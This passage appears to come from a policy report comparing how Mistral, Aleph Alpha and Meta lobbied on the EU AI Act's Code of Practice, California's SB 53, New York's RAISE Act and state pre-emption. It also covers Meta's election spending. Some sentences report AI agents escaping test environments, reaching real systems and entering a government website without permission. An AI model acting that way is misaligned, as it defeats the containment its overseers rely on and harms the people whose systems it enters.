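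The Commission refused and published the Code on 10 July, and the GPAI duties took effect on schedule. By then, Mistral had announced that it would sign the Code, as had OpenAI and Anthropic. Aleph Alpha committed to it on 29 July, according to MLex's *Aleph Alpha signs EU’s code of practice for AI models* (2025). Meta had instead said that it would find its own way to comply with the law.

### The Code's three chapters

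The chapter on transparency contains a standard form on which a developer records how it trained the model, what data and energy it used, and how it distributes the model. The developer keeps the form up to date, shows it to the authorities on request and passes the relevant parts to firms that build on the model.

Under the copyright chapter, a signer promises not to bypass paywalls when it collects text from the web, to exclude sites known for piracy, and to obey the machine-readable signals publishers use to refuse permission. It must also take steps to stop the model from reproducing protected works, and give rights holders a way to complain.

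The third chapter, on safety and security, is by far the longest and concerns only systemic-risk models. The developer writes a framework explaining how it will assess risks and when it would consider a risk unacceptable. The developer must always examine four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation of people; and loss of human control over the model. Before release, it sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model. Outside evaluators normally have to test the model too, unless, for instance, it is similar to one already shown to be safe. After a serious incident, the developer has 2 to 15 days to make a first report, depending on the harm.

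Signing therefore carried different obligations for the three companies. Aleph Alpha had stopped trying to build the largest models, so in practice only two chapters applied to it. Mistral may have been in the same position, since it was unclear whether its largest models crossed the compute threshold. Meta had already crossed it with Llama 3.1 and could expect all three chapters to apply to its best models.

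That can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all three chapters. Unlike them, Meta had released the weights of its largest models, which makes the Code's requirement to watch for incidents after release much harder to meet. But Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, did not mention this problem in the remarks the press quoted.

### What a signature changes

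The AI Act applies to companies whether or not they sign the Code. Signers can rely on the Code to show that they meet their obligations, but this is weaker than the legal presumption of compliance that an official European technical standard would provide once one exists. The Commission could therefore still find that a signer had broken the law.

The Act requires a company outside the Code to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The Commission suggested that such a company could compare its measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. It also warned that it might ask for more information, because it would know less about how the company worked. If Meta tested a new model for help with cyberattacks without using outside evaluators, it could argue that its own staff were equally capable. But it would have to justify each such difference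 from the Code, while a signer could point to a commitment that the Commission had already accepted.

Kroet wrote in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* that companies that signed the code could expect more legal certainty, while other companies could expect more inspections. The AI Office said that in the first year it would treat signers that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

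Kaplan said that the Code brought "legal uncertainties for model developers" and "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The second complaint has some merit. The Act does not tell developers to set up a complaints desk for rights holders, for instance, and its explanatory text asks for independent testers only "as appropriate". But a code that merely repeated the law would have been useless, and a company that thinks a measure excessive can refuse to sign, as Meta did. The first complaint is weaker, because refusing to sign left Meta with more legal uncertainty than its rivals. It did not know in advance which alternatives the Commission would accept.

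Kaplan also cited the European companies that had asked for more time, saying that Meta shared their fear that over-reach would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe". Mistral, the best-known model developer among them, signed anyway. It had good reason to, because it sells to European banks and public authorities, which may want a supplier whose compliance they do not have to investigate themselves. Meta, as an advertising company, has less to gain from reassuring customers in this way.

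### Complaints about how the Code came about

Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code with contributions from about 1,000 participants. Because the Code would bind the model developers, the Commission invited them to separate workshops with the experts. At the end of April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published an investigation of the process. According to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*, they concluded that "Big Tech enjoyed structural advantages from early on" and that technology companies, mainly American ones, had pressed the Commission to weaken the text.

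It is reasonable to ask developers whether a proposed test is technically feasible, but separate meetings also let them argue about what the rules should require without hearing from the people the rules were meant to protect.

One change in the text fits the watchdogs' account. The first draft, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers would have to examine. The final Code leaves it out of the four risks that developers must examine, though they must still consider risks to fundamental rights when deciding what else to examine. A developer could therefore follow the Code without testing whether its model favours applicants with local names. The experts may have made the change because discrimination depends heavily on the application, as Mensch argued in 2023. No published evidence shows that a particular company obtained the change.

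Meta's refusal complicates the watchdogs' case a little. Meta was one of the companies with privileged access but still found the result too strict to sign, so access evidently did not get it everything it wanted. As model developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha could use the same route, but the watchdogs' main finding concerned much larger companies.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission refused in July 2025 to delay the AI Act, but in November it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk AI, arguing that the technical standards were not ready. The postponement was the main change to the Act in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The Commission wanted the new start date to depend on when the standards were ready, but to be no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover.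 In 2026 the Parliament and the member states, who preferred certainty, turned these deadlines into fixed start dates.

The German government had asked for something similar. In a letter of more than ten pages that autumn, it proposed delaying both groups of high-risk rules by one year, according to heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*. The article adds that Digital Minister Karsten Wildberger had first raised the idea months earlier. The rules for recruitment tools were eventually delayed by 16 months.

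Only one item on the German list directly concerned the definition of a systemic-risk model. The government wanted the definition to depend on more than training compute. Aleph Alpha and its partners had criticised compute thresholds in October 2023, but so had many others. The request failed, and the threshold did not change.

The government also wanted to:

- delete the assessment of effects on fundamental rights that some users of high-risk systems must carry out, which would include a town council that used the hiring tool;
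- extend the research exemption to tests under real-world conditions;
- give all small and medium-sized firms, with up to 249 employees and €50 million in turnover, a concession that the Act reserved for firms with fewer than 10 employees.

heise online objected that the last change would exempt 99% of EU companies from many of the Act's obligations. That overstates it. The concession, in Article 63, only allows a firm to run a simpler quality-management system, and the firm must still meet the Act's other requirements. The criticism of the research exemption was stronger. Training a model always involves research, and the exemption is not confined to universities, so a wide enough version could have swallowed the rules.

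The Omnibus left in place the four basic duties on GPAI developers and the extra ones for systemic-risk models, all of which already applied when the Commission proposed it. The Commission also proposed to give its AI Office more authority over applications whose maker also developed the underlying model. If Mistral sold a hiring tool that ran on its own model, for example, the same office could supervise both.

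The timetable is now nearly the opposite of what Mistral and Aleph Alpha wanted in 2023. In the hiring example, the model's developer already has legal duties, but the software firm has no high-risk duties until December 2027. Mensch's "second order pressure" from buyers with their own legal obligations can have little effect before then, because most of those obligations do not yet apply.

### What Aleph Alpha and Mistral asked for

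In the Bundestag's lobby register, Aleph Alpha reported spending between €50,001 and €60,000 on lobbying in 2025, with staff time equivalent to half a full-time job. Five people were authorised to lobby for it, including its two chief executives, Ilhan Scheer and Reto Spörri. It also belonged to the German AI Association and to Bitkom, a larger digital trade association.

The July 2026 version of the entry lists four aims. The first is a workable German law to implement the AI Act, with little bureaucracy, clarity about which authorities will supervise the market, and close involvement of the German government while the Commission writes its guidelines. Another is a practical and uniform application of the Act across Europe that protects the interests of providers based in Germany. The company also wants authorities to interpret copyright law in a way that is open to new technology. The fourth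 aim has a heading about data protection, but its description repeats the text about the AI Act word for word, apparently by mistake.

None of the four asks lawmakers to exempt models. Most of the specific requests concern applications, since national authorities supervise those and the Commission is responsible for GPAI models. The guidelines the entry refers to also deal largely with the rules for high-risk systems, banned practices and the labelling of AI content. Aleph Alpha, which asked for rules on applications in 2023, now wants those rules to be light as well.

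The entry does not show who owns the company or whether it still trains models. Andrulis, who told Bergen in 2024 that Aleph Alpha would keep training them, is no longer one of its legal representatives. Aleph Alpha signed the Code in July 2025, which suggests that it still saw itself as a model developer then, because the Code offers little to a firm that only uses other companies' models.

By November 2025, Mistral's requests had moved further from the Act. That month it signed an open letter whose 44 signatories, including Hugging Face and Mozilla, wanted openness at the core of European digital policy. MLex's *Mozilla, Mistral AI, others say openness should be core* (2025) summarises their argument that technology anyone can use, modify and share would make Europe more independent.

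On 24 February 2026 Mensch met Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner. They talked mainly about competition policy and the Digital Markets Act, the EU law on the market power of the largest technology companies. According to Comte and Crofts, he told her that effective competition in AI depended on "sufficient electricity" and "quality data", and discussed how to compete with the biggest cloud companies. Two months later Mistral AI published a policy playbook that called for "simplifying regulation without sacrificing values" and for measures to attract talent and pay for European computing infrastructure.

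These are requests for resources and markets more than for relief from rules on models. They are consistent with what Mensch said in March 2025 about Europe's real problems, and make it easier to believe he meant it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the GPAI duties were binding, but the Commission could not punish anyone for neglecting them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents and information from developers. It can also evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and can require access to the model, including its source code, to do so. If it finds a problem, it can require the developer to comply with the law, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also impose fines, which a developer may challenge in the EU's Court of Justice.

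The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so its potential impact differs among the three companies. Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $164 billion, so its limit would be close to $5 billion. If Mistral reached its target of €1 billion in revenue for 2026, its limit would be €30 million. A company with sales as low as Aleph Alpha's in 2023 could in theory face a fine of more than fifteen times its annual sales. This is very unlikely because the Commission has to keep fines proportionate, but the €15 million figure gives some support to the old complaint that small developers have more to fear from legal risk than large ones.

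Developers have until August 2027 to comply with the Act for models they placed on the EU market before August 2025. These include Llama 3.1 and the earlier versions of Mistral Large. Newer models must comply as soon as they enter the market.

None of the three companies is known to have faced formal action under these powers by early December 2026. The EU inquiries reported in the press that autumn concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, after their agents got out of test environments.

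### Mistral and the call to slow down

In May 2026 Mensch dismissed the discussion around Anthropic's model Mythos, which Anthropic had withheld from general release, as "fear-mongering". He said that models from Mistral and from other American and Chinese firms could already detect security flaws, according to The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026). The danger he saw in letting Mythos scan the French military's source code was dependence on an American supplier. In June he accused his American competitors of "marketing de la peur" (marketing by fear) and argued that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted regulation simply to stop others from catching up, as reported in franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026).

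In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging developers to improve their models more slowly. He wanted leading developers to agree on safety standards voluntarily, because legislation takes time, and asked for a waiver from competition law so that they could develop safety measures together. Evaluators based permanently inside the companies would check that they kept to the standards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind announced on 15 September that they were working on a body to oversee AI risks.

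Mistral answered the same day. "Some incumbents are using this moment to consolidate their market position," it wrote, as quoted in *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026). Without naming these incumbents, it accused them of promoting regulation designed to favour them over competitors.

The rest of the statement was less combative. Mistral acknowledged that AI models become powerful actors once they have some freedom to act and access to tools. It said the risk was not only technical, and that careless deployment of AI agents had had serious consequences in recent months. It argued that a company needs suitable computing infrastructure, proper supervision and strict separation of access rights to deploy a model safely. The fullest account is AFP's *Empresa de IA Mistral critica atores que buscam 'fortalecer sua posição'* (2026).

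Mistral neither rejected regulation as such nor proposed any. Its three conditions could become legal duties for whoever deploys an agent, which would be the kind of application-level regulation it had always preferred. The conditions, its signature on the Code and its playbook suggest that Mistral would accept roughly the existing European law with less paperwork, and perhaps rules on deploying agents, but would resist new limits on how fast anyone may develop models.

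#### Who would gain from a slowdown

Most of the European reactions Reuters collected supported Mistral. Roland Lescure, the French finance minister, said he could "clearly see their self-interest" in making everyone behind them slow down. Raphael Auphan of the Swiss software company Proton called the American proposals "totally self-serving". Ben Brooks of Black Forest Labs, a German AI start-up, warned that "arbitrary thresholds" separating large laboratories from newcomers would discourage open innovation, much as Aleph Alpha had argued in 2023. Daniel Abbou, head of the German AI Association, thought the debate was irrelevant to European firms, which first had to catch up. Germany's digital ministry considered it unrealistic to stop AI development when Europe needed digital sovereignty.

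If only the leading developers slowed down, Mistral would have more time to catch up, so it should welcome a slowdown of that kind. Lescure's objection that a slowdown would entrench the leaders holds if the followers have to slow down too, or if they have to meet standards that the leaders wrote to suit themselves. Amodei called on the leading developers to coordinate voluntarily, but he also wanted legislation in parallel, and a law could apply to all developers.

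Kristian Kersting, a professor of AI at the Technical University of Darmstadt, objected to who would write and enforce the standards. If a few large companies decide what counts as dangerous, choose the inspectors and obtain an exemption from competition law, he told Loeve and colleagues, "that is no longer genuine regulation". A public authority with its own inspectors could meet this objection. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, thought it was time to accelerate but supported the proposal for independent evaluators inside AI companies.

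AFP reported that some experts accused Anthropic and OpenAI of seeking publicity. Both companies had a possible commercial motive, as they had confidentially filed for stock-market listings and hoped for valuations close to $1 trillion. But OpenAI then postponed its listing because of concerns about AI safety, and on 28 September it cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said did not meet its safety standards. Both decisions were expensive, which suggests that OpenAI was not acting only to protect its lead.

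Mistral's own interest was just as clear, since it sells custom AI systems to companies. In a post on X on 14 September, Mensch advised companies not to slow down in building their own models and AI systems, adding that they would face no apocalypse if they kept going. That spring, he had also asked the French state to buy European AI.

#### "Negligence"

On 29 September Mensch told CNBC that the American debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". He said that agents with many tools can do things nobody expects, so companies need systems to contain them, and that Mistral gives its customers ways to monitor their agents. *A cover for the negligence* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mistral had no plans to slow down.

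He could point to three cases Anthropic had described, in which its models reached the internet during a test and got into an organisation's real systems, and to an OpenAI agent that had entered an Australian government website without permission that September. Members of the American administration were just as suspicious of the call for a slowdown. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told technology companies to stop pretending that their motives were "purely altruistic", and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, spoke of a "coordinated campaign" of fearmongering.

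The charge of negligence sits awkwardly with Mistral's older arguments, which the table sets beside its statements of 2026.

| Subject | 2023 to early 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What a model is | A neutral tool, like a programming language | A powerful actor once it has tools and some freedom |
| Source of danger | Applications, and how people spread harmful content | Careless deployment of agents |
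| Who should prevent harm | The application maker, using tools from the developer | Whoever deploys the agent, with supervision and limited access |
| Legal duties on models | Unjustified | Mistral signed the Code, and Mensch called compliance manageable |
| Whom regulation favours | Large companies with many lawyers | Incumbents that help to design it |
| Warnings of catastrophe | Lacking evidence | "Fear-mongering", and a cover for negligence |

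The first row shows the clearest change, since a programming language doesn't break into websites on its own initiative. Mistral can argue that it has been consistent, because it attributes the danger to the freedom and tools that someone gives a model, not to the model itself. On that view, an agent is an application, and the model is still harmless until someone builds it into something.

But in the cases that Anthropic described, as in the July attack on Hugging Face, the developer itself had given the model its tools as part of a test. A law that imposed Mistral's own three conditions on such tests would be model-level regulation, though Mensch has not publicly drawn that conclusion.

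His position on uses is also harder to maintain now that Mistral sells more than models. Asked about military customers in May 2026, he told AFP, "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business," according to Space War. Defence brought in between 10% and 15% of Mistral's revenue, with contracts for the armed forces of France, Singapore and Luxembourg. In 2023 he could say the same of a downloaded model and leave responsibility to the application maker. Mistral now offers a platform of autonomous agents that carry out tasks for customers, so by his own earlier argument, it bears some responsibility for how those agents behave. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for defence, so it will not settle how much responsibility Mistral bears in the military case.

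## Meta and US state laws after the veto, 2025 to 2026

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed its successor, SB 53. That December, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Both laws regulate AI models themselves, but they leave out most of what Meta had fought in SB 1047. By then Meta was also spending heavily on state legislative elections.

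### What California and New York require

SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. Most of its duties apply to large developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, what it does to reduce them, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. A risk is catastrophic if the model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.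 The law also protects employees who report dangers.

The framework must cover risks from a developer's own use of its models, including unreleased models, a subject that Article 28b had left unclear.

The RAISE Act was much stricter when New York's legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul signed the bill only after its sponsors agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

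| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent harm | Reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | None beyond following the developer's own framework | None beyond following the developer's own framework |
| Shutdown capability | Required for models the developer controls | Not required | Not required |
| Copies modified by others | Developer partly responsible | No continuing duty | No continuing duty |
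| Outside audits | Every year | Not required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

Neither law exempts open weights or singles them out. If Meta released a covered model for download, it would have to publish the same documents as a company that kept its model private. It would not have to monitor how others used their copies, but it would have to report any serious incident it discovered.

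SB 53 therefore does little directly to stop a criminal from downloading a model and using it to write malware. The developer must publicly explain how it assessed that danger, and the state can fine it for lying or for ignoring its own framework. But a developer can comply by setting a lax standard and meeting it, whereas SB 1047 would have let a court consider whether the standard was good enough.

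### Meta's position and its allies' positions

Meta spokespeople gave SB 53 qualified support in September 2025, saying that the company favoured balanced regulation and that the bill was a step in that direction, though it could be better. Two months earlier, Meta had refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice.

The two decisions can be reconciled. The Code normally requires outside evaluators, while SB 53 only requires a developer to say whether it used any. Meta had already published a framework in February 2025 saying it would not release a system that it judged to be high-risk, so SB 53 largely made an existing practice mandatory. SB 53 may also not have applied to Meta at first, because even the largest Llama 3.1 model was below the law's compute threshold.

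Trade groups to which Meta belonged were more hostile. The California Chamber of Commerce and the technology association TechNet opposed SB 53. In New York, the AI Alliance told lawmakers in June 2025 that the RAISE Act was unworkable, referring to the stricter text before Hochul's amendments.

Meta is not known to have published its own position on the RAISE Act, and the alliance's letter can't simply be taken as Meta's view, because the other members have their own interests. Still, membership lets a company take a moderate position in its own name while its associations attack the same bill. Meta could have publicly asked its associations to stop, but there is no sign that it did.

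Meta also spent at least $4.6 million lobbying California officials directly in 2025, far more than in any other year since it began in 2010, according to CalMatters. It made 34 further payments, totaling $1,245,000, at the request of California officials including Newsom, Route Fifty (2026) reported. Such payments usually go to charities that an official supports. Newsom's spokesperson said they "do not influence the governor or any state decision-making". The payments are legal and public, and nothing connects them to a particular decision on SB 53.

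### Committees for state elections

In August and September 2025 Meta set up two super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The first was for California only. According to Fox Business' *Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates*, it would back candidates who supported AI and opposed strict regulation, and California's legislators had introduced more than 50 AI bills in a year.

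The second committee, the American Technology Excellence Project, covers several states. TechStory reported that a Republican strategist and a Democratic consulting firm manage it together. Meta told CIO Dive that state legislators had introduced more than 1,100 AI-related bills in 2025 and that the growing patchwork of laws could hinder innovation. Brian Rice, Meta's vice-president for public policy, called state lawmakers "uniquely positioned" to keep America ahead in technology.

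By early 2026, Meta had set up two more political committees, one for Republicans and one for Democrats. It had by then committed a total of $65 million, its largest political spending to date, according to The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*, which relied on the New York Times.

| Committee | Where it spent | Money in | Known spending |
|---|---|---|---|
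| American Technology Excellence Project | Several states | $45 million, of which it refunded $22 million | About $329,000 by the end of 2025 |
| Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California | California | $20 million, of which it refunded $3 million | About $1.2 million on the governor's race; $602,000 on a housing measure |
| Forge the Future Project | Republicans, first in Texas | $2.75 million by the end of March 2026 | $1.36 million by then |
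| Making Our Tomorrow | Democrats, first in Illinois | $750,000 at the start | $340,000 on early advertising |

The first two committees account for the whole $65 million. The published figures do not show whether the money for the two newer ones came out of that sum or was in addition to it.

The figures for Forge the Future come from its tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Forge the Future Project*. Texas Scorecard found in campaign finance reports that the group spent more than $1.2 million on candidates in the Texas Republican primary of March 2026. About $495,000 of this went to Kelly Hancock, who was running for comptroller, the state's chief financial officer. Meta was building three AI data centres in Texas.

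In Illinois, Making Our Tomorrow backed four Democrats in primaries for the state House: Paul Kendrick, Adam Braun, Aja Kearney and Jaime Andrade. *Meta Pours $750K into Illinois Primaries Ahead of Social Media Tax Vote*, from the investing site Rallies, lists measures the legislature was about to consider, including taxes on social media, a two-year halt to incentives for data centres, and limits on the algorithms that minors see. None of these is a rule on AI models. Meta described its committees as a response to AI laws, but it also owns social networks and builds data centres, so friendly legislators are useful to it on all those subjects. The $65 million therefore can't be treated as the amount Meta was willing to spend to avoid another SB 1047.

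*Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the committees refunded Meta $25 million in July and August 2026, leaving them with $40 million. A Meta spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and would not explain them. Other donors also pulled back. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reportedly cancelled a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future, the largest of the industry's networks in congressional races.

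That network and a rival one, Public First, put $50.7 million into congressional primaries. Public First supports tighter rules, and its donors include Anthropic's chief executive. According to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, $21.3 million of the total went into a single Democratic primary in New York, for or against Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the state assembly. Sledge suggests that this race and public anger about data centres persuaded the industry to keep a lower profile. Meta's committees were not part of either network, so whether Meta's refunds had the same motive can only be guessed.

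### The November results

Meta's political spending was most successful in California, where it also funded a committee with Google. The committee, California Leads, got most of its money from the two companies and spent $17 million supporting moderate Democrats against more left-leaning ones. Grow California, funded principally by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen and the investor Tim Draper, spent $24 million for the same purpose. Wolffe (2026) reports in *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* that the two committees accounted for 30% of all independent spending on the state's legislative races. Almost all the candidates favoured by tech-backed committees won, and at least nine business-backed Democrats will enter the legislature.

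One of them is Mark Pulido, who ran for an Assembly seat covering parts of Orange and Los Angeles counties. Voice of OC (2026) reported that California Leads had disclosed over $1.2 million in support for him by May 2026. Between 9 April and the June primary, outside groups spent $9.2 million promoting Pulido and attacking the labour leader Ada Briceño, most of it from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen. Briceño told Wolffe that her opponent got through the primary "because of the $10 million that was spent against me". Her own polling had put her well ahead. Internal polls and a losing candidate's explanation are weak evidence, but a spending advantage of that size could easily have decided a legislative primary.

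Annalisa Perea, a Fresno city councillor, also won with help from a Meta-funded committee (Wolffe, 2026, *Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election*). For other races there are only donations to report. California Leads gave $100,000 to a committee supporting David Penaloza for the Assembly, according to lists kept by the state's campaign finance regulator, the FPPC (2026). The lists also show that Meta's own California committee gave $602,000 to the campaign for Proposition 1, an affordable housing bond measure also unrelated to AI. The same committee spent about $1.2 million supporting Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee for governor.

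The committees' high success rate is partly due to their choice of races. KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* reports that, according to political analysts, the committees won mostly by backing Democrats in safe Democratic districts, where the real contest was between two Democrats. In one such contest, the union-backed Jackie Elward beat an opponent on whom a committee of two Silicon Valley billionaires had spent nearly $4 million. Meta had no known role in that race.

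Even a bloc of nine among 120 members can change the outcome of a vote. SB 1047 passed the 80-member Assembly with 49 votes, and a bill needs 41. If nine of those supporters had been replaced by members who abstained or voted no, the bill would have fallen one vote short. But nobody knows how the new members will vote on AI, and some of the people they replace may have opposed SB 1047.

Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed in the congressional races lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First called the outcome "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". It was a defeat for Leading the Future and its allies more than for Meta, but it still matters to Meta because only Congress can pass a law that overrides state laws.

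### One rule for fifty states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws aimed at AI. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta urged the Senate to keep the ban. The Senate removed it from the bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws by executive order. The order, issued in December 2025, told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list those it considered onerous. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this one relied on the threat of lawsuits and lost funding, and the administration still needed Congress for a permanent override. In March 2026 the White House recommended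 a statute that would bar states from regulating AI development or penalising a developer for a crime that someone else committed with its model.

That last point would have given Meta, in every state, the protection it did not get in SB 1047. The first point would have ended SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

Congress is not known to have passed a law overriding state AI laws by early December 2026. In September, Zuckerberg and other technology executives signed Trump's "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", a voluntary pact that sets out safeguards and leaves the companies to police themselves. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Anastasakos. Democrats won control of Congress in November, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). From January 2027, an override will therefore need their support as well as Trump's signature. They look unlikely to support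 a bill that only cancels state laws, but they might support one that replaces those laws with federal duties.

Meta's published argument is about the patchwork of state laws, and its political committees are a way to cope with it. Meta put $65 million into state politics, which it would have had little reason to do if it had been certain that Congress would soon override the states.

There are stronger arguments for a single national rule than the count of 1,100 bills. A developer trains one model for the whole country, and once it publishes the weights, anyone in any state can download them. In practice, it therefore can't release a model that is lawful in 49 states but unlawful in the fiftieth. The strictest large state would then decide for everyone, including people who cannot vote there. The federal government is also better placed to test for some of the worst dangers, because it holds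 classified knowledge about nuclear and biological weapons that no state agency has.

Cost is a weaker argument, at least for Meta. The Future Society estimated that documentation and quality management under Europe's draft rules would cost €360,000. If all fifty states required separate paperwork at that cost, the total would be €18 million. That is about 4% of annual revenue for the smallest company that SB 53 counts as large, which is a real burden, but roughly 0.01% for Meta. The fifty-state scenario is also well beyond the present situation, in which two states have nearly identical laws. A developer that complies with SB 53 already meets most of New York's requirements, though it must also report incidents faster and deal with another office.

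Critics of pre-emption worry about what would replace the state laws. The 2025 ban contained no federal duties for developers of the largest models, so nothing would have replaced those laws for ten years. General law on negligence, fraud and discrimination would have survived, as supporters could point out, but it applies after someone has been hurt, whereas SB 53 makes a developer explain its precautions beforehand.

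The gap could be wider for applications. Many of the state bills concern particular uses of AI, such as hiring, medical advice or faked images. Since January 2026, for instance, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions, and has forbidden uses that discriminate. A sweeping override of state laws could remove the duty to tell applicants, so someone rejected by a biased hiring tool would have a right to sue but no way to discover the bias. Opponents of SB 1047 had said that lawmakers should regulate uses like this one instead of models. A company can consistently want both kinds of rule to be national, but it can't then cite state rules on applications as the reason rules on models are unnecessary.

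The disagreement is therefore more about whether federal rules should come before an override of state laws than about who should regulate. If Congress first enacted duties like those in SB 53 and then barred the states from adding to them, most of the critics' case about frontier models would no longer apply. Their remaining objection would be that the fifty states could no longer try better rules. If Congress overrode the state laws first, the companies would have little reason to help pass federal rules to replace them.

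### Open weights after Llama

When Meta campaigned against SB 1047, it was defending its practice of releasing model weights openly as well as its own interests. That practice has since become less certain. In April 2025, Meta released two of its Llama 4 models with open weights but held back the largest, Behemoth. That July, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its reorganised AI laboratory, and kept the weights private. In August, it announced a plan to release the weights of the newer Muse Spark 1.2, Fortune reported.

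So Meta has neither abandoned open weights nor kept to Zuckerberg's position of 2024. It now decides model by model, as Mistral always has.

Meta's public arguments also changed. Two of Sherman's three complaints in 2024 had concerned open models. The statements that launched the committees in 2025 were about American leadership, innovation and the burden of differing state laws, arguments that a company with only closed models could also have made. The statements came a few weeks after Zuckerberg's cautious letter and more than half a year before Muse Spark.

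The timing is consistent with Meta having dropped its open-source principle when its business changed, but doesn't prove it. SB 53 doesn't hold developers responsible for modified copies of their models, so in 2025 Meta had no such clause to oppose in California, and a complaint about open source would not have applied. The argument against a patchwork of state laws also suits an election fund better, since few voters have an opinion on fine-tuning. Meta's response to a new bill that did hold developers responsible for modified copies would be a better test. In 2024 Meta had strong commercial reasons to fight such a bill. A company that sells access to a closed model would have fewer, and might even find the rule useful against rivals that still give their models away.

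## Whether the expectation of commoditization explains the lobbying

According to the economic explanation, a company that expects thin margins will resist legal duties on models because it may never earn back the fixed cost of complying. One that expects a lasting lead will accept or even welcome them, because the same cost is a greater burden on firms trying to catch up. Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Meta all fought rules on models, so testing this explanation requires comparing them with companies that have different prospects, and OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic faced many of the same laws.

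The prediction depends on which companies a law covers. Article 28b applied to every foundation model, so it would have burdened followers more than leaders, and OpenAI or Google should have been fairly comfortable with it. SB 1047 and SB 53 exempted all but the largest models. Leaders had less competitive reason to welcome those bills, because the bills did not cover most of their smaller competitors.

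It is also unclear which companies expected models to become commodities. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had the best claim to a lasting lead, but Fortune observed in March 2025 that any performance advantage became a commodity so quickly that it was unclear how even OpenAI and Anthropic would ever make a profit. If their executives privately agreed, we can learn little from the comparison. Microsoft is even harder to classify, because it had a large stake in OpenAI's success but also sells cloud computing, a business that benefits when models are cheap.

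### Seven companies and four decisions

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for binding rules, compiled company positions in *Indicator Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025) and again four months later in *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). The LessWrong post *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025) covers much of the same material and is at least as critical of the industry. MLex's *Anthropic to sign EU AI Act’s code of practice for AI models* (2025) lists the early signatories of the Code. Microsoft told KQED that it had taken no position on SB 1047, and Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024) reported OpenAI's and Anthropic's positions on the bill. Anthropic published its own endorsement of SB 53.

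An empty cell means that no position is on record.

| Company | EU draft, 2023 | SB 1047, 2024 | Code of Practice, 2025 | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Opposed, per Social Europe | | Signed, per MLex | |
| Aleph Alpha | Opposed, per Social Europe | | Signed, per MLex's separate report *Aleph Alpha signs EU’s code of practice for AI models* | |
| Meta | Opposed strict duties, per Future of Life Institute | Opposed, per Future of Life Institute | Refused, per Kroet | Qualified support once the legislature had passed it, per *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* |
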